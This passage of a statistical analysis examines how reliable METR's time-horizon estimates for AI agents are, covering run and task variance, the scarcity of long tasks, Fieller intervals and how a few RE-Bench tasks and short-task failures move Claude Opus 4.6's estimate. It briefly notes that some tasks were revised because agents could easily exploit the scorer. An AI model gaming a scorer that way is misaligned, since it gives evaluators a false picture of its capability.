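| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | 0.1 | 3.6 |

The contrast is clearest for Claude Opus 4.5, whose interval with Vivaria ran from 104 to 1,285 minutes, yet its horizon changed by only 19 minutes in the second test. Some of the changes in the table aren't due to chance, because GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria. When METR compared three models across the two platforms on the expanded suite, no horizon changed by more than three minutes.

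The split of GPT-5's tasks into thirds suggests how large run-level variation should be. Of the total variance of 0.25 for a single run, 0.17 comes from differences between tasks and 0.08 from chance differences between runs of the same task. Averaging six runs per task divides the chance part by six, to 0.014, or about 8% of the remaining variance. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so an interval for a rerun of the same tasks should be about 28% as wide as one for a new suite.

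On TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. If the same pattern holds across the suite, 95% of the variation due to runs alone would fall between about 176 and 260 minutes. That narrower range applies only to the 228 tasks METR happens to have, so a claim about software tasks in general requires the wider interval. However, comparisons between agents on the same tasks can be more precise because much of the error is shared.

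### What extra runs can buy

If the slope is known to be 0.6 and the tasks are independent and at the 50% point, an interval of plus or minus one doubling requires 43 tasks with one run each. More runs per task reduce that number only slightly. The next table uses GPT-5's ρ of 0.67.

| Runs per task | Effective runs per task | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 36 | 72 |
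| 3 | 1.29 | 34 | 102 |
| 6 | 1.38 | 31 | 186 |
| 24 | 1.47 | 30 | 720 |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 29 | – |

Running each task twice instead of once reduces the number of tasks needed by seven. Going from six runs per task to 24 reduces it by only one and requires nearly four times as many runs in total. No number of runs can reduce it below 29.

Extra runs may still be worth their price, because a run is cheap and a task is expensive. If building and timing a task costs C and one run costs c, the best number of runs per task for a fixed budget is

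√((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ at 0.67, six runs per task is best when a task costs 72 times as much as a run. That ratio is plausible. Kwa and colleagues calculated that more than 80% of successful agent runs cost less than a tenth of what a human would be paid for the same task. About four people typically attempt each task, so paying them would usually cost as much as 40 or more runs, and writing the task adds to that. METR's six runs therefore look sensible, and a large increase would be poor value for estimating a horizon.

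Repeated runs are more useful for questions about the existing tasks. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the chance variation in the suite's average pass rate, which helps to detect whether a change in an agent's tools has affected its results. Repeated runs also show which tasks an agent passes reliably and which it passes only sometimes. With one run per task, it is impossible to distinguish the two or to estimate ρ.

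Adding new tasks narrows the interval for the horizon itself more than adding runs does. Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 3.5 doublings wide on TH1 and 2.1 on TH1.1, which has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more. With ρ at 0.67, going from six runs to unlimited runs on the TH1 tasks would have narrowed the interval by only about 4%, to 3.4 doublings.

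## What happens when the 50% point nears the longest task

Long tasks had no special importance in the information weights, which were calculated as if the slope were known. But METR fits each agent's slope and horizon to the same runs, and the two are hard to estimate separately when nearly all the tasks are shorter than the horizon.

Suppose an agent passes 80% of one-hour tasks. Curves with quite different slopes fit that result:

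| Slope | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 1 hour | Success at 8 hours | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95% | 80% | 27% | 3.3 hours |
| 0.6 | 93% | 80% | 40% | 5.0 hours |
| 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 55% | 11 hours |

On tasks of an hour or less, the three curves differ by at most about five percentage points, yet their horizons differ by more than a factor of three. At eight hours, the gap between the highest and lowest curves is 28 points, so a modest number of eight-hour tasks could show which curve is most accurate.

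### The cost of estimating the slope

When the fit estimates both the horizon and the slope, the variance of the horizon, in squared doublings, is approximately

Var(log₂ h) = (1/β²) × [1/S + d²/Q]

S is the sum of the tasks' information weights, p(1 − p). The distance d is the number of doublings between the horizon and the average position of the tasks on the log scale, weighted by p(1 − p). Q measures the tasks' spread by summing their squared distances from that average, with the same weights.

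The formula treats the fit as a line on the log-odds scale. The line's height at the weighted average length has variance 1/S, its slope has variance 1/Q, and the two errors are uncorrelated. The 50% point is d doublings away from that average, so any error in the slope is multiplied by d, which adds d²/Q to the variance. Dividing by β² converts the variance from log-odds to doublings.

If the slope is known, the d²/Q term disappears and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The term also disappears if the informative tasks lie evenly on both sides of the horizon, because d is then zero. If every task had the same length, Q would be zero and no amount of data could determine the slope. METR had a similar problem when it extended the method to other benchmarks, many of which publish only an overall percentage. That percentage is not enough to estimate both the slope and the horizon, so METR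 set the slope to 0.6 in those cases and estimated only the horizon.

The formula changes the value of long tasks considerably. The next table shows how much the standard error would grow if METR removed some of the TH1.1 tasks, for an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. The calculation uses the number of tasks in each range of human time.

| Tasks removed from TH1.1 | Increase if the slope is known | Increase if the slope is estimated |
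|---|---|---|
| 31 of the roughly 59 tasks between 30 minutes and 8 hours | 16% | 7% |
| The 5 tasks of 16 hours or more | 3% | 9% |
| All 31 tasks of 8 hours or more | 32% | 88% |

When the slope has to be estimated, losing the five longest tasks increases the error slightly more than losing 31 medium-length tasks. Losing all 31 long tasks nearly doubles the error. Losing medium tasks matters less because many others cover the same part of the curve, while there are few other results for estimating how quickly success falls at the long end.

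### How precision falls as headroom runs out

Headroom is the number of doublings from an agent's horizon to the longest tasks in the suite. To isolate its effect, assume a suite with λ independent tasks in every doubling of human time, from far below the horizon up to a sharp cut-off. Also assume that the agent attempts each task once, the logistic curve is correct and the human times are exact.

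If the cut-off is far above the horizon, the weights add up to S = λ/β and d is zero. The standard error of log₂ h is then

SE = 1/√(βλ) doublings

For a slope of 0.6 and 16 tasks per doubling, this is 0.32 doublings. The table gives the standard error as a multiple of this value as headroom shrinks, for the same slope.

| Position of the horizon | Multiple if the slope is known | Multiple if the slope is estimated |
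|---|---|---|
| 2 doublings below the longest task | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1 doubling below | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| At the longest task | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 doubling above | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 doublings above | 2.1 | 5.0 |

When an agent's horizon equals the longest task, the suite loses half of its information weight because it has no tasks above the horizon. This loss raises the error by a factor of 1.4. The unknown slope brings the total factor to 2.2, because the weighted average task length is now 2.3 doublings below the horizon. To match the precision of a suite whose tasks extend well past the horizon, METR would need nearly five times as many tasks per doubling. If the horizon were two doublings past the longest task, it would need 25 times as many.

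The multiples depend on slope times headroom, so an agent with a shallower curve needs more headroom for the same precision. For example, two doublings of headroom at a slope of 0.3 give the same multiple as one doubling at a slope of 0.6.

Using one slope for all agents would avoid much of the penalty. Weaker agents have horizons well within the suite's range of task lengths, and their results would determine the slope for the strongest agents too. A strong agent's estimate would be biased if its success rate falls faster or more slowly with task length than average. In METR's comparison of modelling methods, a shared slope lowered Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to a little over eight.

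### Why the interval stretches upwards

A standard error describes an interval that extends equally far above and below the estimate, measured in doublings. Real intervals for strong agents extend further upward. An agent that passes many eight-hour tasks is very unlikely to have a two-hour horizon, so its successes set a fairly firm lower limit. Only failures can set an upper limit, and they have to come from tasks long enough that failure reflects difficulty rather than the occasional lapse that occurs at any length. A suite that ends near the agent's horizon contains few such tasks.

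The same asymmetry appears in the arithmetic. The distance d from the weighted average to the horizon equals the log-odds of success at the average, divided by the slope. If an agent's horizon is at the longest task, d is 2.3 doublings. Underestimating the slope by a quarter then increases d to 3.1 and raises the horizon by 0.8 doublings, while overestimating it by a quarter reduces d to 1.8 and lowers the horizon by only 0.5. As the estimated slope approaches zero, the horizon grows without limit, but however steep the slope is, the horizon stays above the weighted average as long as the agent passes more than half of the tasks there.

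The intervals that METR (2026) published with TH1.1 follow this pattern. The table shows how far each interval extends below and above the estimate, in doublings. Headroom is the distance to 30-hour tasks.

| Agent | 50% time horizon | Headroom | Interval below the estimate | Interval above the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 4.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 3.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
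| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The lower part of the interval barely changes, while the upper part is longer for the two strongest agents. Claude Opus 4.5's earlier interval, from the TH1 suite, which had 14 long tasks, ran from 1.4 doublings below the estimate to 2.1 above. The new suite shortened the lower side by half a doubling and the upper side by almost one. Adding long tasks would be expected to have this effect, but METR also changed and added shorter tasks at the same time.

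When a conventional benchmark saturates, strong models become hard to tell apart because their scores bunch together. Lee notes that frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On a saturated time-horizon suite, the estimates can still be far apart, but their intervals become so wide that the differences mean little.

### Fieller's interval

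This problem has an exact solution when the estimates are normally distributed. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that finding where a fitted line reaches a chosen value means dividing one uncertain estimate by another, and that the standard solution is a theorem E. C. Fieller published in 1940. Researchers use it routinely in bioassay, and SAS's statistics manual *The PROBIT Procedure* describes applying it to the dose that produces a given response rate.

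The theorem tests every possible value of the ratio and keeps those that are compatible with the data. Here the ratio is d, and the limits are

[d ± (z/β) × √((1 − g)/S + d²/Q)] / (1 − g), where g = z²/(β²Q)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Subtracting the estimated d from each limit gives the interval around log₂ h. The quantity g measures the uncertainty in the slope relative to the slope. When g is close to zero, the limits are almost the same as the symmetric ones. As g grows, dividing by 1 − g shifts the centre of the interval upwards and widens it.

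When g reaches 1, the interval has no upper limit. This happens when the estimated slope is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, which means a flat curve is compatible with the data. An agent with a flat curve and a success rate above 50% would never reach a 50% point.

von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, give a picture of why this happens. Plot the slope estimate on the horizontal axis and the log-odds at the weighted average on the vertical axis. The ratio is the steepness of a line from the origin to that point. The uncertainty forms an ellipse around the point, and the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse give the limits of the interval. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where the slope is zero, one of the compatible lines is vertical and the ratio can be arbitrarily large. If the ellipse includes the origin too,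 the data do not exclude any value.

The next table shows both kinds of interval for an idealised suite that has 16.3 independent tasks per doubling of task length and a longest task of 30 hours. It assumes a slope of 0.6 and estimates that happen to equal the true values.

| Estimated horizon | Headroom in doublings | Symmetric 95% interval | Fieller's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 hours | 2 | 4.3 to 13 hours | 4.5 to 15 hours |
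| 15 hours | 1 | 7.5 to 30 hours | 8.4 to 39 hours |
| 30 hours | 0 | 12 to 78 hours | 14 to 140 hours |
| 60 hours | −1 | 15 to 250 hours | 23 to 1,200 hours |
| 120 hours | −2 | 14 to 1,100 hours | 31 to more than 250,000 hours |

The lower limit remains useful throughout. For an agent estimated at 120 hours, the suite could still show that the horizon was probably above 30 hours, but it would put almost no constraint on how high the horizon might be. If correlation between tasks halved the information, g would be above 1 for that agent and there would be no upper limit.

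Franz cites a theorem showing that any procedure that always gives finite limits for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level, which is worse than sometimes giving an unlimited interval. The standard bootstrap is one of these procedures, because its limits are percentiles of a finite set of resampled ratios. METR's hierarchical bootstrap also uses percentiles, so it would give a finite upper limit even for an agent whose results could not support one. In Franz's simulations, the problem arose when the denominator was close to zero.

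E, Hannig and Iyer (2009) compared several intervals for the median lethal dose on a logistic curve, including the symmetric interval, Fieller's and one based on likelihood ratios. In their simulations, a fourth type, which they derived from R. A. Fisher's "fiducial" argument, was more stable than those three.

### The calculation for TH1.1

TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. They range from 8 to 30 hours, which is 1.9 doublings, so there are about 16.3 tasks per doubling. The density between one minute and eight hours is similar, at about 15 tasks per doubling, so the idealised suite is a fair first approximation.

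An agent with a 12-hour horizon has 1.3 doublings of headroom. For a slope of 0.6, the standard error would be 0.32 doublings if the horizon were well inside the suite's range, but the limited headroom multiplies it by 1.47, to 0.47. The 95% interval therefore extends 0.93 doublings either way, a factor of about 1.9, from 6.3 to 23 hours. If the slope were known, that factor would be 1.7.

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 has the same centre but is twice as wide in doublings, running from 5 to 66 hours. It extends 1.3 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above. Most of the difference disappears if the calculation becomes more realistic, one step at a time:

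| Cumulative changes to the calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 16.3 tasks in every doubling, slope 0.6, symmetric interval | 6.3 to 23 hours |
| Use TH1.1's task counts for each range | 6.1 to 24 hours |
| Use Fieller's interval | 6.8 to 31 hours |
| Lower the slope to 0.41 | 5.6 to 43 hours |
| Reduce the information by 30% | 4.9 to 65 hours |

The uneven task counts have little effect by themselves, because the many tasks between 8 and 16 hours largely make up for the shortage above 16 hours. Fieller's interval accounts for some of the upward stretch.

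The lower slope comes from Claude Opus 4.6's own results. According to figures in METR's modelling note, its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, 3.4 doublings below its 50% horizon. This implies a slope of 0.41 instead of the typical 0.6. With a shallower curve, each attempt is less informative about the horizon, and the suite's 1.3 doublings of headroom cover a smaller part of the decline in success rate.

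The 30% reduction represents the correlation between tasks in the same family. Its size was assumed to make the calculation match METR's interval, and is hard to justify. The calculation counts one run per task, but METR's six runs give about 1.4 times as much information as one if GPT-5's results are typical. To end up 30% below the one-run figure, correlation within families would have to remove about half of the information from the six runs. That is a lot for families that average about three tasks, or about two without the very short SWAA tasks, although some families are much larger. Part of the 30% may instead come from METR's family weights, or from resampling a small number of long tasks, which the large-sample formula handles poorly.

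Even so, the calculation accounts for the general shape of the published interval without unusual assumptions about the agent. If the tasks are independent and the slope is 0.41, the upper limit is already 43 hours, well beyond the longest task in the suite.

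## Evidence that a few long tasks set the result

If long tasks matter as much as the formula implies, adding some should narrow the intervals of the strongest agents much more than those of other agents. METR came close to running this experiment in January 2026, when it replaced TH1 with TH1.1. Tasks of eight hours or more more than doubled, from 14 to 31, while shorter tasks increased by about a quarter, from 156 to 197. METR also re-estimated some older models on the new suite, so their results can be compared before and after the change.

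### Intervals on TH1 and TH1.1

METR gives both sets of results for seven models. The table shows each horizon in minutes, with its 95% interval in brackets. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower one measures the interval's width.

| Agent | TH1 | Ratio | TH1.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 11.5 | 320 (170 to 729) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 4.1 | 214 (117 to 480) | 4.1 |
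| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 3.4 | 121 (74 to 201) | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 3.3 | 101 (58 to 170) | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 3.4 | 60 (32 to 106) | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 4.0 | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 4.1 | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | 4.3 |

The ratio fell sharply only for Claude Opus 4.5, the agent whose time horizon is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Its interval was far wider than any other in the table on TH1, but is about as wide as GPT-5's on TH1.1.

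If every task contributed equally to every agent's precision, going from 170 tasks to 228 would have narrowed all seven intervals, measured in doublings, by 14%. Claude Opus 4.5's interval narrowed by 40%, while the other six ranged from 19% narrower (o3) to 11% wider (the later GPT-4).

The formula that allows for an unknown slope gives a more specific prediction of how much each part of the expansion should narrow an agent's interval. The next table shows its predictions for two agents with a slope of 0.6, assuming independent tasks spread evenly within each range of human time.

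| Change to TH1 | 5-hour horizon | 1-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Add only the 17 extra tasks of 8 hours or more | 18% | 6% |
| Add only the 41 extra shorter tasks | 10% | 15% |
| Add both | 25% | 20% |

Adding a long task helps about four times as much as adding a shorter one for the five-hour agent, but most of the gain for the one-hour agent comes from the shorter tasks.

The difference in narrowing between the two models was larger than the formula predicted. Claude Opus 4.5's interval narrowed more than predicted, which is unsurprising because the formula is symmetric and understates how far the upper limit extends near a suite's longest tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval hardly changed, although the formula predicted that it would narrow by about a fifth, possibly because many of the shorter tasks added were similar to ones already in TH1 and so provided less information than independent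 tasks would have.

The comparison therefore supports the claim about long tasks, but mostly because of one agent. GPT-5 had the second-highest horizon, and its interval didn't narrow.

### What else changed between the suites

METR changed much more than the number of long tasks between TH1 and TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Of the revised tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human time and 13 got both. Only 102 of TH1.1's 228 tasks were unchanged from TH1.

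These revisions are the hardest confound to rule out. METR generally changed or removed tasks because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or agents could easily exploit the scorer. These faults make results on tasks of a given length more erratic. If some of the faulty tasks were long, repairing them would have helped the strongest agent most, just as adding long tasks would. Refitting the TH1.1 results without the added long tasks would separate the two effects.

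The change of testing software is a less likely explanation for the narrower interval. On the TH1 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's interval was almost the same with Inspect (106 to 1,258 minutes) as with Vivaria (104 to 1,285 minutes), and it narrowed only when the tasks changed.

The horizons also changed, and an agent's interval tends to widen as its horizon approaches the end of the suite. For example, on a fixed set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with Vivaria to 164 with Inspect, and the ratio of its upper to lower limit rose from 4.4 to 6.2. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11% between the suites, which should have widened its interval slightly, so this confound works against the observed result.

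GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and according to the formula, the lost headroom should have widened its interval by only about 4%. The extra tasks should have narrowed the interval by much more than that, so the rise in horizon does not explain why the width stayed the same.

### The 14 tasks between one and four hours

A month before TH1.1, shash42's *How to game the METR plot* raised a similar problem with TH1, which had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. It argued that these tasks could not support the conclusions people were drawing about the pace of AI progress, the quality of individual models or the race between companies.

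Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR introduced the measure, was the main example. It passed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long (plus or minus 15 percentage points). That result alone would suggest a 50% time horizon of about an hour and a half or more, but METR estimated 59 minutes. The model failed every task between two and four hours long, and shash42 argued that these failures pulled the fitted curve below the model's results on shorter tasks.

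Only six tasks were in the two-to-four-hour range, and most came from cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspected that Anthropic had been cautious about training its models in cybersecurity because the skills are dangerous. If so, the leading model's horizon depended partly on Anthropic's approach to cybersecurity training.

shash42 also warned that companies could raise their models' horizons, even inadvertently, by training on the subjects the tasks cover, since the paper describing HCAST lists each task's topic. shash42 did not accuse any company of doing this deliberately, but argued that passing one or two more of the 14 tasks would raise a model's horizon significantly.

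Overall pass rates give a rough idea of how much each extra task raises the horizon. One commenter put them at 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. If these are simple averages over TH1's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed the equivalent of about 15 more tasks than o3, and its horizon was three times as long. That is between nine and ten extra tasks for each doubling of the horizon, which is about how many tasks the suite has per doubling of task length. Each extra task raised the horizon by about 8% on average. Between one and four hours, where TH1's tasks were more thinly spread at seven per doubling, each would raise it by about 10%.

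Passing two more long tasks could raise a model's time horizon by about a fifth. That is enough to change which model leads the chart, but it is small compared with the uncertainty intervals, which usually extend by a factor of two in either direction.

One of the original paper's authors, a METR researcher, accepted part of the criticism, replying that the number and distribution of tasks were near the top of the list of reasons people overrate time horizons. Another METR researcher, speaking personally, disputed shash42's separate suggestion that choosing a logistic curve had produced the exponential trend.

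METR (2026) then published a fuller reply in a January note on the method's limits, written by one of the paper's main authors. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was then 4 hours 49 minutes, and the author had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The suite was small because METR had put quality ahead of quantity and because building tasks and timing people on them was very expensive. METR had done only the work needed to establish a sound long-run trend, which mattered more than the precise horizon of any one model. The author wrote that the number of tasks was originally fine but was "becoming a problem" because too few tasks were longer than two hours.

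The count of 14 does understate the evidence behind each estimate, because the logistic curve also uses results from shorter and longer tasks. Another commenter found this by re-estimating the horizons with local fits, which rely mainly on tasks close to the length in question, and got intervals only "a bit wider" than METR's. That agrees with the information weights, which fall slowly near the horizon. But the extra precision depends on the curve having the right shape, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on tasks of one to four hours fitted it badly.

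### Claude Opus 4.6 and the RE-Bench tasks

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026 with an estimate of about 14½ hours, then lowered it to 11 hours 59 minutes on 3 March after correcting the regularization mistake. The corrected interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so its upper limit is 13 times its lower one. It is proportionally wider than Claude Opus 4.5's interval on TH1, even though TH1.1 has more than twice as many long tasks. The larger suite gave a useful interval for Claude Opus 4.5 but did not have enough long tasks to do the same for Claude Opus 4.6.

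METR's staff warned people not to rely on the 14½-hour estimate. Lee quotes David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's Joel Becker suggested in an interview with Lee that adding or removing one task might have produced an estimate of 8 or 20 hours.

Removing 34 of TH1.1's 228 tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR excluded these tasks in a March 2026 recalculation because their instructions and solutions are publicly available, so a model could have seen them in training. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%.

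METR compared the model with Claude Opus 4.5 on the six public tasks that the older model did not always pass. Four of these were eight-hour RE-Bench tasks.

| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model with reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Get a language model to solve programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Work out a scaling law from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
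| Repair a model with damaged embeddings | 50% | 100% |

The other two tasks are both from HCAST. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 83% of its runs on the first, where its predecessor had passed none, and neither model ever passed the second. METR concluded that RE-Bench accounted for almost all of the difference.

These four tasks make up less than 2% of the suite. They have so much influence partly because they are among only 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Each also counts as its own family, so it has full weight in the fit. Passing them also makes the fitted slope shallower, which moves the 50% point to a longer task duration.

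The scores seem to be genuine. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised information about the RE-Bench tasks. High scores also fit the model's known strength in optimisation. The 12-hour and 7-hour figures therefore describe two different mixes of work, and the second does not correct an error in the first. The suite has too few long tasks to establish how much of each mix should be optimisation.

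The private-task estimate lies inside the published interval, but METR's bootstrap probably understates the chance of such an estimate. METR counts the four tasks as separate families, so only about one in 60 resampled suites omits all of them. If METR counted them as a single family, more than a third would omit them. The grouping is a matter of judgement, because the tasks involve different technical problems but Claude Opus 4.6's results suggest that they test a common skill.

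The RE-Bench result suggests that Becker's example, given in conversation, overstates how much a single task can change the estimate. Removing the public tasks lowered the estimate by 0.74 doublings. If the five RE-Bench tasks caused the whole fall, each accounted for about 0.15 doublings on average, or roughly a tenth of the horizon. The fall in Becker's example, from 14½ hours to 8, is 0.86 doublings, so a single task would need nearly six times as much influence. Tasks above 16 hours do have more influence than eight-hour ones, but probably not that much more. The RE-Bench result supports a weaker claim, that a handful of tasks can nearly halve the estimate.

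In April 2026, other critics complained that METR's intervals were too wide to separate models with obviously different abilities, and that its chart misled readers by cutting off the top of Claude Opus 4.6's interval. They blamed the wide intervals on a lack of long tasks and asked why METR had not added more. At a minimum, they wanted tasks lasting from 16 hours to five days.

A METR researcher agreed that the shortage of long tasks was a real problem and said Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was beyond what TH1.1 could measure accurately. The researcher defended comparisons between models, since much of the error comes from tasks the models share, but thought METR should present the uncertainty better. More money alone would not fix the shortage. METR had already developed a set of long tasks with the research group Epoch AI, but the tasks were less like the existing suite than METR wanted, and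 models had partly saturated them before they were finished.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour limit

METR had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for a limited period in March 2026. On 8 May it published a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and added the warning about estimates above 16 hours to its measurements page.

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR considered measurements at 16 hours or longer "unstable and less meaningful than at ranges with better task coverage" because its suite had only five tasks of that length. METR said that the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, but that the results were not robust enough for precise comparisons or extrapolation.

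The longest tasks are 30 hours long, so the upper limit of 55 hours depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond them. The lower limit is still useful, as expected with so little headroom.

The width of the interval is more surprising. The next table compares four models on TH1.1. The first two results predate the regularization correction.

| Agent | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Ratio of limits |
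|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

Claude Mythos Preview has less headroom than Claude Opus 4.6, but its interval is only half as wide by this measure. A steeper success curve could explain the difference, since Claude Opus 4.6's slope was only about 0.41. With a slope of 0.6 and a 15-hour horizon, Fieller's method gave an interval of 8.4 to 39 hours on the idealised suite, with a lower limit close to that of Mythos. The width therefore depends on the slope as well as on the shortage of long tasks. When long tasks are scarce, the upper limit depends heavily on the slope, which can differ a lot between two strong models.

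Claude Mythos was the last model METR added to the chart, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR's page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon, though METR says it has limited capacity and does not test every release.

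## How the assumed curve lets short tasks move the estimate

The information weights give very short tasks almost no influence on a strong agent's 50% time horizon, but this holds only if the logistic curve correctly predicts how often the agent fails them. If the agent fails them more often than the curve predicts, a couple of failures can move the horizon by hours.

### The cost of failing an easy task

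Logistic regression finds the curve with the highest log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the curve gives to the observed results. On a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9%, a success lowers this sum by only 0.001, but a failure lowers it by 6.9. That is ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 50%, which lowers it by 0.69.

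In the March 2026 modelling note for METR, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with the organisation, describes an agent that passes 90% of a set of tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%. With ten tasks and one failure, the log-likelihood is −6.9 under that curve and −3.3 under one that predicts 90%. The second curve makes the results about 39 times more probable, which pushes the fitted curve strongly downward for short tasks.

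The curve has only two parameters, so it can't drop for short tasks alone. Lowering all of it would worsen the fit to medium-length tasks, so most of the adjustment comes from a shallower slope. That lowers the curve for short tasks but raises it for long ones, where a strong agent has few results to constrain it.

If one success becomes a failure, log₂ h changes by approximately

(1/β) × [dD/Q − 1/S]

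As before, S is the total information weight, Q measures the spread of the tasks, and d is the distance from their weighted average length up to the horizon. D is how many doublings the failed task lies below that average. The 1/S term is the effect of a lower overall pass rate, which reduces the horizon. The other term is the effect of the changed slope, which raises the horizon when the agent is strong and the failed task is short.

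The next table applies the formula to an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, tested on TH1.1 with every task weighted equally.

| Human time of the failed task | Predicted success | Log-likelihood cost of failure | 50% time horizon after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 99.9% | 6.9 | 14.5 hours |
| 1 minute | 99.7% | 5.7 | 13.8 hours |
| 15 minutes | 97% | 3.4 | 12.5 hours |
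| 1 hour | 90% | 2.3 | 11.9 hours |
| 8 hours | 59% | 0.9 | 11.0 hours |
| 24 hours | 35% | 0.4 | 10.5 hours |

Failing a 15-second task raises this agent's estimated horizon by about a fifth and flattens the fitted curve's slope from 0.6 to just under 0.5. Failures on tasks shorter than about 45 minutes raise the estimate, and failures on longer tasks lower it.

The table is consistent with the information weights, which describe a task's average effect when the curve is right. Under this curve, the agent fails a 15-second task once in a thousand attempts, so the large effect of such a failure rarely matters. Suppose instead that the agent has an extra 1% chance of failing any task, perhaps by misreading the instructions. That adds only two failures across the 228 tasks, but raises the estimated horizon to about 14 hours and lowers the slope to about 0.47.

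METR's family weights reduce the influence of the shortest tasks on the estimate. The 66 SWAA tasks come from only five families, so each task has a low weight in the fit.

The effect also depends on headroom, the supply of tasks well beyond the horizon. When there are plenty of these tasks, d is close to zero and the slope term disappears. Failing the 15-second task would then lower the 12-hour estimate to about 11.5 hours. Short tasks can raise a strong agent's horizon mainly because long tasks are scarce, so this objection to the claim about long tasks is partly a consequence of that claim.

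### Claude Opus 4.6 without its short-task failures

Barry tested this effect by changing every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitting the curve. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours.

These horizons imply that the slope rose from 0.41 to about 0.65. The two curves cross at about five and a half hours:

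| Human time | Predicted success, real results | Predicted success, altered results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The model's predicted success on a 30-hour task fell from 37% to 24%, even though its results on long tasks had not changed. The original prediction therefore depended partly on how often the model had failed tasks that take people a few minutes.

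Most of the effect probably comes from tasks between one and 15 minutes, because Barry found that dropping all the SWAA tasks changed horizons by less than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in the experiment. Barry attributes this to its position closest to the end of the suite, and that explanation fits the formula.

The 9-hour figure is based on results the model did not achieve, so it isn't a corrected estimate. But the experiment suggests that the 12-hour figure is too high, because lapses on five-minute tasks are weak evidence that a model can do 30-hour ones.

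### The regularization error

Until 3 March 2026, METR's own code flattened the curves further. For each agent, it maximised

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The β² term is the regularization penalty. It pulled every slope towards zero, and there was no good reason to expect slopes near zero.

The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak models and had less effect on those in between. Like failures on easy tasks, it flattens the curve, which pivots around the tasks that provide most of the information. Horizons above the pivot, where strong agents' lie, move up, and those below it move down. The 80% horizons generally fell.

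METR corrected the error by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's estimate to 12 hours. The model's failures on easy tasks still flatten its curve after the correction.

### Other curves for the same results

Barry then fitted about ten alternatives, which reduce the influence of easy failures in different ways. Some change the shape of the curve:

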